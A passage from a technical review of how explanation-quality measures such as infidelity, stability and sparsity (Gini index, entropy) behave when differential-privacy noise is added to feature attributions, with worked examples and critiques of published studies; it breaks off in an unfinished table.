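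When there are only four features, a top-2 overlap of 1/2 is no better than chance, because two random top-2 sets overlap by half on average. In general, the chance level for top-k sets from d features is k/d, so the same overlap would be far above chance for the top ten of 784 pixels. Rank correlations have a chance level of 0, but they give the bottom of the list as much weight as the top. In an image with hundreds of nearly irrelevant pixels, a little noise can reorder those pixels and lower the correlation while the top ten stay the same.

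Distances between scores can hide changes in rank. The lists (0.31, 0.30, 0.29) and (0.29, 0.30, 0.31) are only 0.03 apart, yet the first feature drops from first to last. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, found this pattern in four tabular datasets. They reran SHAP on the same model and input, and compared the disagreement between runs with the disagreement between simulated random lists. When measured by Euclidean distance, disagreement between runs exceeded the simulated level in roughly 0% of comparisons. When measured by which features were in the top three, that share reached 49% with a transformer model on a credit dataset of 45,000 records. The researchers chose the parameters behind the simulated level, so these percentages are not significance tests.

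### Why stability alone proves little

An explainer that returns (1, 1, 1, 1) for every input and every model is perfectly stable under all four changes. Yeh and colleagues point out that such a constant attribution has the best possible max-sensitivity but contains no information about the model. In the running example, its infidelity for single removals is 7.5, worse than the noisy list's 3.25.

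A privacy mechanism can also make attributions stable without making them accurate. Suppose a system adds noise once, stores (5, 1, 3, −2) and returns it for every later request. Every rerun matches, but the infidelity is still 3.25. Storing the list is sensible for privacy, because returning it again is post-processing and loses no more privacy, whereas a user who received fresh noise each time could average 100 answers to make the noise ten times smaller. But rerunning the system doesn't measure the effect of the noise, so an evaluator has to draw the noise again or compare the stored list with the noise-free one.

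Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem in ordinary SHAP, whose scores change with the random sample of reference records (the background). Using cluster centres instead of a random sample made the reruns agree much more closely, but cluster centres are a different point of comparison from the full data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features obtained with cluster centres differed from those obtained with the full background by more than the simulated level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

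### Smoothing

Making an explanation more stable doesn't have to make it less faithful. SmoothGrad explains many copies of the input, each with a little Gaussian noise, and averages the results. Yeh and colleagues analysed this kind of averaging for any explainer φ. They proved that the max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is at most the average max-sensitivity of φ at the nearby inputs. For infidelity they proved that

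INFD(smoothed φ at x) ≤ C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × average INFD(φ at nearby inputs).

C₁ is small when the explanation fluctuates much more between nearby inputs than the model's response to a perturbation does. C₂ is at most 1 and is small when the errors of nearby explanations cancel out. The bound is meaningful only if C₁ is below ¼, and it guarantees an improvement on the nearby average only if C₂ is less than 1 − 2√C₁. For example, if C₁ is 0.04, C₂ must be below 0.6.

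A function with small ripples shows why this can work. Take f(x) = x + 0.1 sin(100x) at x = 0. The gradient there is 11, but it swings between −9 and 11 within a short distance. Moving from 0 to −1 lowers the output by about 0.95, whereas the gradient implies a drop of 11, so its infidelity for this step is about 101. If SmoothGrad uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the ripples average out and the smoothed gradient is almost exactly 1. The infidelity falls to about 0.003, and the explanation barely changes between nearby inputs.

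Yeh and colleagues compared three gradient-based explainers with and without SmoothGrad on three image datasets. SmoothGrad did not worsen max-sensitivity or infidelity in any of their twelve comparisons. On handwritten digits, it cut the max-sensitivity of the plain gradient from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. The benefit was smaller elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photos, for example, it left the max-sensitivity of one version of the gradient explanation at 1.15 and cut its infidelity from 15.99 to 13.94. Decker and colleagues also found lower sensitivity with SmoothGrad than with plain saliency on all five image architectures they tested.

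These results apply to modest smoothing. Averaging over a very wide neighbourhood mixes in explanations of inputs barely related to the original, and as the neighbourhood grows, the average approaches the uninformative constant.

### How much do explanations vary without privacy?

Private training produces a new model, so an experiment on its effects has to account for the variation that any retraining causes. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, reported early on that the seed affects explanations from attention weights, gradients and LIME. Later studies have separated the sources of this variation.

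Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 models that differed only in their initial weights, the order of the training data or dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Another pool varied all three. They compared models with similar accuracy, using only inputs for which both models predicted the same class. On three tabular datasets, different initial weights generally reduced top-k overlap the most, and varying all three had a similar effect. Data order and dropout mattered less. The differences between these sources of randomness were smaller on two image datasets.

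Models with similar accuracy also differed in their predictions. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies within a pool had a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point, but for up to about half of the test images, at least two of the near-best models predicted different classes.

For text, the variation depends on the task. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, fine-tuned 200 language models per dataset with different seeds, kept those of equivalent accuracy, and explained texts on which they all agreed. They then correlated each model's explanation with the average explanation of the others. The correlation was nearly perfect when the models only had to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James". When a random word replaced "James", no particular word identified the second class, and the correlation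 for that class fell to about 0.7, although the models still classified every test sentence correctly.

Each explanation resembles the average more than it resembles another single explanation, because averaging removes much of the individual variation. If the models' deviations from the average are independent, two explanations that each have a correlation of 0.7 with the average have a correlation of only about 0.7², or 0.49, with each other.

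When models are retrained on very little data, their explanations may agree no more than they would by chance. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) describes a study of heat stress in corals that used gradient saliency to select features. Across seeds, the selected sets scored between 0.00 and 0.06 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored higher, between 0.13 and 0.30, when the seed stayed the same and the training samples changed. The initial weights therefore influenced the selection more than the choice of samples did.

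Whether retraining the model or rerunning the explainer causes more variation depends on the setting. Hwang and colleagues found that retraining generally caused more disagreement on datasets of 392 and 988 records, while rerunning SHAP caused more on datasets of about 45,000. For the transformer on the large credit dataset, two SHAP runs on the same model gave different top features in 42.9% of comparisons. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), which explained predictions about students on five courses, found much more variation across five model seeds than across five explainer seeds. An experiment that always retrains the model and reruns the explainer together cannot show how much variation comes from each.

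Measured stability also depends on the level of detail at which attributions are compared. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) ranks image regions by importance and correlates the rankings of differently trained models. These correlations remained stable across seeds, even though pixel-level maps can vary.

Some of this variation is unavoidable. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when features are strongly related, no ranking of a single model's features can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose x₁ and x₄ carry the same information, and some seeds produce a model that relies more on x₁ while others produce one that relies more on x₄. A faithful ranking has to put x₁ first for one model and x₄ first for the other, but a stable ranking has to use the same order for both. The only way to satisfy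 both requirements is to leave the two features tied, which makes the ranking incomplete.

Their theorem concerns a feature's overall importance in a model, not its score for one prediction. They found unstable importance rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP importance over at least 25 retrained models reduced reversals to below 1%, with ties for equivalent features. With a private model, however, each retraining uses more of the privacy budget, as it does in ROAR.

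Variation between non-private models is the baseline for any claim about privacy. Suppose that two non-private models with different seeds share 60% of their top ten features on average, and that a private and a non-private model share 55%. Privacy does not explain the whole 45% difference in the second pair, because 40% of the list changes without it. The baseline also has to vary the same random choices as the comparison. If the private and non-private models start from the same initial weights, the non-private models in the baseline should share theirs too, or the baseline will overstate how much attributions vary without privacy.

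A researcher can isolate the privacy noise in DP-SGD by training several models with the same initial weights and sampling of examples, redrawing only the noise each time. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports on 500 training runs per setting on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy varied more between seeds with private training than without it. The variation was much smaller when fine-tuning an existing model than when training one from scratch. Accuracy is only an indirect guide to attributions, but if attributions vary in the same way, a single private run could make the effect of privacy look much larger or smaller than it usually is.

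## How is sparsity measured?

A faithful and stable attribution can still be too long to use. If a lender's system scores 200 features for one refusal, few applicants will read past the first few. The lender can shorten a sparse attribution without losing much. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (Chalasani, Chen and colleagues, 2018) also uses the example of loans, where customers, data scientists and regulators all want a decision explained simply.

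The usual argument for sparsity is that people can handle only a few features at once. Papers on attribution measures mostly assume this rather than test it. Decker and colleagues state as a premise that people learn more from sparser attributions because they take less mental effort. Bhatt and colleagues cite an argument from the philosophy of science for minimal explanations and refer to other researchers for studies with human subjects. A better sparsity score is therefore not evidence that anyone understood the explanation better.

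The right number of features to list also depends on the reader. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) contrast a patient who wants to reduce a cardiac risk with a scientist studying protein interactions. The patient needs a short list in which every feature makes a difference. The scientist may prefer a longer list, because an expert can rule out an irrelevant feature but may never learn of a relevant one that was left out.

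### Three measures

The simplest measure is the feature count, the number of features whose absolute score exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the count is 3 for the original list (6, 3, 1, 0) and 4 for the noisy list (5, 1, 3, −2). With a threshold of 1.5, the counts are 2 and 3, and with a threshold of 2.5 they are both 2, so the threshold determines whether the noisy attribution counts as less sparse. Subhash and colleagues point out that most attributions have no obvious gap between important and unimportant features, which makes any threshold somewhat arbitrary.

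A threshold of 0 is useless for noisy attribution scores. Hurley and Rickard (2008) explain in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* that it treats a tiny score the same as a large one. Laplace or Gaussian noise almost never leaves a score at exactly 0, so the count of nonzero scores almost always equals the total number of features, however small the noise is.

The Gini index avoids thresholds. Economists developed it to measure inequality of wealth, and Chalasani and colleagues apply it to the absolute values of the scores. With those values sorted from smallest to largest as v₍₁₎, …, v₍d₎, and with V as their sum, the index is

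G = 1 − 2 × Σₖ (v₍ₖ₎ / V) × (d − k + ½) / d.

For the original list, the sorted shares of the total are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Multiplying them by 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125 respectively and adding the results gives 0.25, so the index is 1 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.50. The noisy list has an index of about 0.30, so the noise made the attribution less sparse by this measure. Even very heavy noise would not bring the index down to 0.

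The index is 0 when all features have the same absolute score. Chalasani and colleagues give its value as 1 when a single feature has the whole score, but the formula gives 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of features. The maximum is therefore 0.999 for a 784-pixel image but only 0.75 for four features, so the original list's index of 0.50 is two-thirds of its maximum.

Bhatt and colleagues use entropy instead, and call it complexity. They divide each absolute score by the total to get a share pᵢ, and then compute

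H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Lower entropy means a sparser attribution. Entropy is 0 when one feature has the whole score and ln d when all d features have equal scores, or 1.39 for four features. The original list has an entropy of 0.90 and the noisy list 1.24. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of features, about 2.5 for the original list and 3.5 for the noisy one.

### Comparing the measures

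Hurley and Rickard tested fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria named by analogy with wealth. Only the Gini index met all six. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports that a newer measure, the PQ Index, also meets them all. Bhatt and colleagues use a different entropy formula, so Hurley and Rickard's results for entropy don't apply to it. The table shows which criteria each of the fifteen measures meets.

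| Criterion | Changed list | Sparsity should | Gini index (0.50 before) | Entropy (0.90 before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood: move 1 from a large score to a small one | (5, 3, 2, 0) | Fall | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| Scaling: double every score | (12, 6, 2, 0) | Stay the same | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Rising Tide: add 1 to every score | (7, 4, 2, 1) | Fall | 0.36 | 1.17 |
| Cloning: repeat the whole list | (6, 6, 3, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0) | Stay the same | 0.50 | 1.59 |
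| Bill Gates: make one score very large | (20, 3, 1, 0) | Rise | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Babies: add a feature with a score of 0 | (6, 3, 1, 0, 0) | Rise | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Entropy fails two of the criteria because it changes when the list is cloned and doesn't change when the list gains an irrelevant feature. Whether this is a weakness depends on the purpose, and Hurley and Rickard concede that the cloning criterion is arguable for some applications. If the aim is to spare the reader effort, a list with twice as many important features is worse, and an extra zero makes no difference. A heat map that spreads its weight evenly over 78 of 784 pixels has the same Gini index, 0.90, as a list that puts all its weight on one of ten features, but the effective number of features is 78 for the heat map and 1 for the list.

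The Gini index and entropy can also rank attributions of the same length in opposite orders. A sparser attribution should have a higher Gini index and a lower entropy. The list (7, 2, 1, 0) is sparser than (5, 5, 0, 0) by the Gini index (0.55 against 0.50) but less sparse by entropy (0.80 against 0.69). In the benchmark by Sithakoul and colleagues, LIME had the best Gini index for neural networks on 73% of datasets but the best entropy on only 62%, so the best method depended on the measure for at least 11% of datasets.

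The Gini index also depends on the input. Integrated Gradients with an all-black baseline gives every black pixel a score of 0, and most of a handwritten-digit image is black. Tables have a similar problem when each category of a feature gets its own column. In a mushroom dataset that Chalasani and colleagues used, 22 features become about 120 columns, and at most 22 of them are nonzero for any one mushroom. Even if those 22 had equal scores and the rest scored 0, the Gini index would be about 0.82. Chalasani and colleagues therefore report how much the index changes between two models on the same data. This is also the safer way to compare a private model with a non-private one.

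### Sparse is not the same as smooth

Some privacy studies treat a different measure, continuity, as a sign of interpretability. For example, Saifullah, Mercier and colleagues (2024) report it in *The privacy-explainability trade-off* for attributions of image and time-series models. Continuity is the sum of the absolute changes in score between neighbouring pixels or time steps, so a low total means a smooth map. The table compares four attributions over eight time steps, each with scores that add up to 8.

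| Attribution | Summed change | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0.50 |
| (2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0) | 14 | 0.50 |
| (0, 0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 16 | 0.88 |

The smoothest attribution is the least sparse, and the sparsest has the largest summed change. The middle two have the same scores in a different order, so they differ in summed change but have the same Gini index and entropy.

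Smoothness is worth measuring because neighbouring pixels often belong to the same object, and a heat map with one bright region is easier to read than one with the same brightness scattered over the image. Random noise that differs from pixel to pixel produces this scatter. But a smooth map can still highlight many features, and its smoothness may come from the explainer. Grad-CAM maps, for example, are smooth because they start from a coarse grid, regardless of what the model has learned.

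Continuity also depends on the scale of the scores, so doubling them doubles the summed change. It is meaningless for most tables, because their column order is arbitrary. Moving the last column of the running example to second place changes the list from (6, 3, 1, 0) to (6, 0, 3, 1) and raises the summed change from 6 to 11, although the explanation is the same.

### Sparse attributions can be unfaithful

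The Gini index and entropy use only the scores, so they can't show whether the scores are right. The next table compares them with infidelity, where each perturbation removes one feature from the running model, f(x) = 6x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 0·x₄.

| Attribution | Gini index | Entropy | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3, 1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (6, 3, 0, 0) | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 0.75 | 0 | 6.5 |
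| (0, 0, 0, 10) | 0.75 | 0 | 36.5 |

Dropping the smallest nonzero score makes the list sparser and reduces faithfulness only slightly. Giving the whole score to one feature reduces faithfulness much more. The last list is as sparse as a list of four can be, but its only nonzero score belongs to the one feature the model doesn't use.

Experiments on real data also show a conflict between sparsity and faithfulness. For a neural network trained on a dataset of diamonds, Sithakoul and colleagues found that LIME's attributions were much sparser than SHAP's, with a Gini index of 0.79 against 0.48. But LIME's faithfulness correlation was lower, at 0.73 against 0.88, and it did worse on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The researchers had expected LIME's attributions to be sparse because its linear model is sparse. Its high Gini index is therefore partly due to the explainer, not the network.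 Dense attributions are not always more faithful, though. Gradient saliency had a Gini index of only 0.44 on the same network, and its faithfulness correlation was the lowest of the six explainers, at 0.30.

The choice of baseline can also make an attribution too sparse. *GANMEX* (2020) studies explanations of why an image classifier chose one class over another. Similar classes differ in only a few features, so the paper treats a sparse map as more likely to be correct. In the paper's tests, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline was about as sparse as the best methods, but the researchers suspected this was partly because it wrongly hid key features. This could happen with the handwritten 3 from earlier. The missing strokes that distinguish it from an 8 are black pixels, which score 0 with a black baseline however much they matter.

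An attribution should be dense when the model uses many features. For f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ at (1, 1, 1, 1), the correct scores are (1, 1, 1, 1), which have an infidelity of 0 but the worst possible Gini index and entropy. The scores (4, 0, 0, 0) are sparser and have the same total, but their infidelity is 3.

Correlated features make sparsity harder to interpret because attribution can be split between them. Suppose x₄ always equals x₁ in the data. The model 3x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ + 3x₄ then makes the same predictions as the original model on every real record. Its faithful attribution is (3, 3, 1, 3), which has a Gini index of 0.15 instead of 0.50, even though it uses no more information than the original model.

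Averaging can have the same effect. If half of a group of retrained models rely on x₁ and half on x₄, the average of their attributions is also (3, 3, 1, 3), so a method that makes explanations more stable can make them less sparse. Bhatt and colleagues give a more extreme example, where the average of two single-feature attributions, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), has the highest possible entropy for two features. They propose two procedures for combining explanations that avoid this. One moves each explanation towards the average, one feature at a time, and continues only while the explanation's entropy falls. The combined explanation has no more entropy than any of the originals, but neither procedure checks it against the model.

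A change in sparsity can also reflect a real change in the model. Chalasani and colleagues studied adversarial training, which replaces each training example with a slightly altered copy chosen to increase the model's error. They proved that in one-layer models, adversarial training tends to shrink the weights of features whose link to the label is weak compared with the size of the alteration. In these models, each Integrated Gradients score is proportional to the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its baseline value, so sparser weights make the attributions sparser while keeping them faithful.

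On five image and tabular datasets, adversarial training raised the average Gini index of Integrated Gradients by 0.06 to 0.17, while accuracy fell by 0.6 to 4.7 percentage points. Some of these models were deep networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The experiments didn't measure faithfulness, so they don't establish that the deep networks' sparser maps were as faithful as the less sparse ones. Any privacy study that reports a change in the Gini index without a faithfulness score has the same limitation.

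### The sparsity of a counterfactual

Researchers also use "sparsity" for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would have led to a different decision. In this context, sparsity means the number of features that have to change, and fewer is better. Subhash and colleagues describe a related idea, the smallest set of features that someone can change to get a desired output from the model. Sithakoul and colleagues leave counterfactuals out of their benchmark because they believe each type of explanation needs its own evaluation framework.

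Suppose the running example's output of 10 is a risk score, every feature is either 0 or 1, and the lender refuses applicants who score above 5. Changing x₁ to 0 lowers the score to 4, so the sparsest counterfactual changes one feature. If the lender instead refuses applicants who score above 0.5, the sparsest counterfactual changes x₁, x₂ and x₃. The attribution is (6, 3, 1, 0) in both cases, and its Gini index is 0.50, because it explains the score and not the lender's cut-off. A dense attribution can also accompany a sparse counterfactual. With the model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ and a cut-off of 3.5, all four features have equal attributions, but changing any one of them to 0 reverses the refusal.

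## What does noise added to a finished explanation do?

Adding noise to a finished attribution doesn't change the model or its predictions, so any change in the measures comes from the noise alone. Most of the effects can be calculated from the definitions above. The calculations before the first experiment below are derived this way and are not published findings.

Suppose a system adds independent Laplace noise of scale b to each score in the running example's attribution, (6, 3, 1, 0). The scale depends on the privacy budget ε and on how much the list can change. The earlier calculation put that change at 10 because it assumed public weights and features between 0 and 1. A system that explains an arbitrary model can't assume this, so it clips the list. If the absolute scores add up to more than 10, it shrinks the scores until they add up to 10. Two people's clipped lists can still differ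 by a total of 20, as (10, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 10, 0, 0) do. Local differential privacy has to hide the difference between any two people's lists, which requires b = 20/ε.

### Infidelity

Infidelity compares the drop in output that an attribution predicts, I·φ, with the actual drop. Noise η changes the prediction to I·φ + I·η. Squaring the new error gives the old squared error, plus (I·η)², plus a product of the old error and the noise. Because the noise has a mean of zero and doesn't depend on the old error, the product averages out to zero. On average over the noise,

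INFD(φ + η) = INFD(φ) + E[(I·η)²].

A given amount of noise raises the average infidelity equally for every model and explainer, whether the original attributions are good or bad. Laplace noise of scale b has a variance of 2b², so it adds 2b² to the average when each perturbation removes one feature, and 2mb² when it removes m features at once. A single draw can give a higher or lower infidelity than the average. The noisy list (5, 1, 3, −2) has an infidelity of 3.25, which is typical of b ≈ 1.3.

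A blank explanation, which gives every feature a score of 0, has an infidelity of (36 + 9 + 1 + 0)/4 = 11.5 for single removals. Once the noise scale b exceeds about 2.4, the noisy attribution is on average worse than the blank one. Keeping b below that level requires an ε above about 8.3, which allows the probability of a result to differ between two people by a factor of about 4,000. With the smaller sensitivity of 10, ε would still have to exceed 4.2. The break-even scale is higher for larger removals (2.8 for pairs of features and 3.5 for all four at once) because the blank explanation's errors grow faster than the noise does.

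A system can avoid doing worse than a blank list by shrinking the noisy scores towards 0, which is post-processing and uses no privacy budget. Multiplying them by 11.5/(11.5 + 2b²) minimises the expected infidelity. At b = 2.4, this halves every score and reduces the infidelity to about 5.8. At ε = 1, where b = 20, the factor is 0.014, which leaves an almost blank list with an infidelity of 11.3. The best factor also depends on the size of the true scores, which the system would have to estimate from public data or from experience with similar models.

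### Rankings

If one feature's score exceeds another's by a gap g, Laplace noise puts the two in the wrong order with probability

½ (1 + g/2b) e^(−g/b).

The table applies this to neighbouring features in the running example, ranked by signed score. The last column is the expected Kendall correlation with the original ranking, which is 1 minus twice the average swap probability over all six pairs.

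| Noise scale b | ε with clipping | Added infidelity | x₁ and x₂ swap | x₂ and x₃ swap | x₃ and x₄ swap | Kendall correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.5% | 3% | 14% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 6% | 14% | 28% | 0.82 |
| 2.4 | 8.3 | 11.5 | 23% | 31% | 40% | 0.54 |
| 20 | 1 | 800 | 46% | 48% | 49% | 0.08 |

At b = 2.4, the scores are no more accurate than setting every score to zero, but much of their ranking is preserved. Readers who need only the ranking can therefore tolerate more noise than those who need the scores, which is why some privacy mechanisms protect the ranking directly. At ε = 1, the order of the two most important features is close to random.

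Noise disrupts the ranking of a long feature list more easily than the pairwise formula suggests, because an important feature must outscore every irrelevant one. The largest of 100 independent Laplace draws with scale b is typically about 4.3b, so an important feature among 100 irrelevant ones must score well above that to reliably rank first.

Faithfulness correlation falls too, by a factor of roughly

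s / √(s² + 2b²),

where s is the standard deviation of the original scores across features. Noise with a standard deviation of a third of s costs about 5% of the correlation. If the noise is ten times as large as s, only a tenth of the correlation remains, so a value of 0.8 becomes 0.08. A value of 0.02 becomes 0.002, a change that nobody would notice on a chart. A faithfulness score that stays flat under heavy noise may only mean that it was close to zero from the start.

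### Stability and sparsity

With fresh noise for every request, two explanations of the same input typically lie 2b√d apart, where d is the number of features. For the four-feature example, this distance is 4b, or 80 at ε = 1, while the original list has a length of 6.8. Cresswell notes more generally that differential privacy requires randomness, so a protected explanation differs each time, which undermines the premise that it gives the true reasons for a prediction.

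Storing each answer doesn't help when the input changes slightly, because the new input gets its own noise. In the running example, even at b = 0.15 (ε ≈ 133), separate noise draws typically cause a difference as large as the earlier max-sensitivity of 0.6. At any budget that gives real protection, the noise accounts for nearly all of the measured instability.

Smoothing helps only if it comes before the noise. A system can average the clean explanations of 25 nearby inputs and add noise once, which uses the privacy budget for a single release. If it adds noise to each explanation before averaging, the same budget has to be split 25 ways under basic composition. Each explanation then gets 25 times as much noise, and averaging reduces that only by a factor of 5, so the result is five times noisier than a single protected explanation. Yeh and colleagues found that modest smoothing can reduce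 infidelity, but this applies to fluctuations in the explainer, not to noise added for privacy.

Noise pushes the count of nonzero scores up to d, but it can move the Gini index in either direction. When Laplace noise is much larger than the scores, the absolute values follow an exponential distribution, and with many features the index approaches 0.5 regardless of the original scores. For Gaussian noise the limit is about 0.41. A heat map with an initial index of 0.90 therefore seems to become denser, and a list of 100 equal scores, whose index starts at 0, seems to become much sparser, although both have turned into noise. Replacing Laplace noise with Gaussian noise would lower the index without making the explanation any more or less informative.

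The limits for the Gini index are lower for short lists. With four features and heavy Laplace noise, the average Gini index is 0.375, below the original list's 0.50. The effective number of features, which is based on entropy, approaches about 66% of d under heavy Laplace noise.

A system can make the explanation sparse again by setting every score below a threshold to zero. This is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. But for only one of 100 irrelevant features to keep a nonzero score, on average, the threshold has to be about 4.6b. At b = 2.4 that is 11, which would also remove every true score in the running example.

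### One person or a group

Luo, Jiang and Xiao (2024), in *Feature Inference Attack on Shapley Values*, conclude that differential privacy is unsuitable for protecting the input behind an individual explanation. They argue that it would require any two people's explanations to be nearly indistinguishable, and that an explanation that hardly depends on the person is of little use. The objection is strong at small privacy budgets, as the row for ε = 1 shows. It is weaker as a general claim, because differential privacy also allows budgets as large as ε = 20, where explanations differ between people but the guarantee is very loose.

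Noise distorts a group's average attributions much less than one person's. A trusted party can average the clipped attributions of n people and add noise once. Replacing one person changes the average by at most 20/n, so the noise scale is 20/(nε). With 1,000 people and ε = 1, the scale is 0.02, and the noise is negligible.

The average attribution no longer explains a particular decision, but it can still be more faithful to that decision than a protected individual explanation. If the features in the running example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average attribution is (3, 1.5, 0.5, 0), which has an infidelity of 2.9 as an explanation for the person at (1, 1, 1, 1). That person's own attribution, clipped and protected with Laplace noise, has a lower expected infidelity only if ε is above about 16.7. With a smaller ε, the lender would explain this refusal more accurately by sending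 everyone the average attribution.

Luo and colleagues also tested rounding as a defence against their attacks, which reconstruct a person's input from the Shapley values that a commercial platform returns. One attack learns from a separate dataset of inputs and explanations, while the other estimates each important feature from its own Shapley value. Rounding each Shapley value to one of 5, 10 or 20 levels barely affected the first attack but weakened the second. Rounding can also give different inputs the same explanation.

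The random error in ordinary Shapley sampling offered almost no protection. On a credit dataset, the attack without the separate dataset had a success rate of 48.2% with no sampling error and 46.9% with the roughest sampling tested, for which 37 random feature orders are enough. An explainer's sampling error can therefore be large enough to concern an auditor while its explanations still reveal the input.

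Shorter explanations didn't protect the features they included either. When Luo and colleagues released only the most important 20% of scores on the Adult census dataset, the average reconstruction error for those features was 0.082, compared with 0.091 when they released all the scores. The features that matter most to the model tend to have the most revealing scores, so releasing only the top scores still exposes those features, even though it hides the others.

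### Noise and faithfulness on four tabular datasets

Allana and colleagues tested whether noise stops attackers from inferring sensitive attributes, and whether the explanations stay faithful. They trained neural networks on four datasets: census incomes (Adult), credit-card defaults in Taiwan (Credit), reoffending in Florida (Compas) and hospital readmissions of diabetic patients (Hospital). They explained the predictions with Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, SHAP and LIME. They then used an attack model to predict two binary attributes, such as sex and race, from the explanation alone.

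The researchers added Laplace and Gaussian noise to the finished explanations, each in two versions, one calibrated to ε = 1 and one of a randomly chosen size. The noise made the attack less successful in 119 of 128 tests. The largest reduction was 49.47%, for guessing sex from Integrated Gradients explanations on the Adult dataset. An attack whose success rate falls this much, to near the 50% expected from random guessing, must have been almost perfect before the noise was added.

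Integrated Gradients can easily leak this much. With a zero baseline, it gives a feature coded as 0 a score of exactly 0, so the score for a column such as "male" can directly reveal that column's value. The attack on Credit was already close to guessing without noise, so noise could do less to weaken it.

Random noise worked about as well as calibrated noise against this attack, although it has no privacy guarantee.

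More surprisingly, Allana and colleagues report that faithfulness mostly stayed at or near the baseline. They measured it with faithfulness correlation, a related correlation between the attribution scores and the drops in predicted probability, and a version of sufficiency that checks whether inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. They conclude that noise protected privacy without harming the explanations.

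However, the probability-drop measure fell on Adult with random Laplace noise and on Credit with random Gaussian noise. Sufficiency also fell for SmoothGrad on Adult and Hospital, perhaps because independent noise leaves fewer pairs of similar explanations to compare. The researchers measured neither stability nor sparsity, so their conclusion about explanation quality covers only faithfulness.

It is hard to see how noise could reduce an attack to chance and leave faithfulness stable. Suppose an attribute's score is *a* for one group and 0 for the other. An attacker who sees only that score can guess the group correctly with probability at most 1 − ½e^(−*a*/2*b*), where *b* is the noise scale. Lowering that probability to 55% requires *b* to be nearly five times *a*. For x₃ in the running example, with a score of 1 or 0, *b* would have to be about 4.7. That much noise adds about 45 to the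 infidelity, which is four times the infidelity of a blank explanation.

Noise can hide a sensitive feature's score and preserve most of the ranking if that score is small. If sex contributed only 0.1 to an output in which other features contributed 3 or 6, noise with a scale of about 0.5 would be enough. This may have happened in some of the tests, but it can't be assumed when the model relies heavily on the sensitive feature, which is the case an auditor most needs to see.

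The attack model may also have been easy to mislead. Allana and colleagues split their attack data into two halves, one for training the attack model and one for testing it. On Adult, they added calibrated noise to 5,373 explanations, the size of one half, which suggests that the model was trained on clean explanations and tested on noisy ones. They themselves suggest that the noise misled the classifier. An attacker who knows about the noise could train on noisy explanations and would probably do better.

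A third possibility is that faithfulness was near zero before the researchers added any noise. The formula for faithfulness correlation implies that heavy noise should have lowered any substantial score. The paper's text describes the scores as stable but gives no values, so it doesn't rule this explanation out. Reporting the score of a random attribution as well would settle the point. If the original explanations did no better than random ones, their stable scores would not show that explanations stay faithful under noise.

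#### How much privacy did ε = 1 buy?

The size of the calibrated noise is uncertain too. Allana and colleagues used Google's differential privacy library to add noise to each explanation value separately, but they state neither a clipping bound nor a sensitivity. According to the documentation for the library's Go version, the caller has to supply both how much any single value can change and how many values one person can affect. The study used the Java version, where the same questions arise.

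If each call treated its value as the person's only contribution, every value used ε = 1. Basic composition then gives the totals below.

| Dataset | Columns per explanation | Total ε at 1 per column |
|---|---|---|
| Compas | 10 | 10 |
| Credit | 23 | 23 |
| Adult | 81 | 81 |
| Hospital | 120 | 120 |

A total ε of 81 or 120 provides no privacy guarantee in practice. If ε = 1 instead covered the whole list, and each score could change by 1, the Laplace scale for Hospital would be 120 rather than 1. The label "ε = 1" could therefore describe either amount of noise.

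Even a scale of 1 would be large for explanations of a probability, because the scores from SHAP or Integrated Gradients then sum to at most 1 in absolute value. Spread over 81 columns, they might have a standard deviation of 0.05, and noise of scale 1 would cut a faithfulness correlation of 0.8 to about 0.03. The reported stability implies that the baseline scores were already very low, that the noise was much smaller, or that the explained outputs had a much wider range. The researchers also found that changing ε below 1 made no substantial difference to the attack, as expected if the noise had already overwhelmed the scores the attack relied on.

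#### Private training in the same study

Allana and colleagues also tried the attack on models trained on synthetic data and models trained with a private version of the Adam optimiser. Neither defence worked reliably. Private training reduced the attack's success in 44% of cases and increased it in the rest, and synthetic data reduced it in 48%. This is unsurprising, because neither method is meant to protect the person behind a query.

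They also report stable faithfulness for the privately trained models, but those models had learned very little. The table compares these models' test accuracy with the share of the larger class in each dataset, which is roughly the accuracy a model would get by always predicting that class.

| Dataset | Non-private accuracy | Private accuracy, ε from 0.01 to 5 | Share of larger class |
|---|---|---|---|
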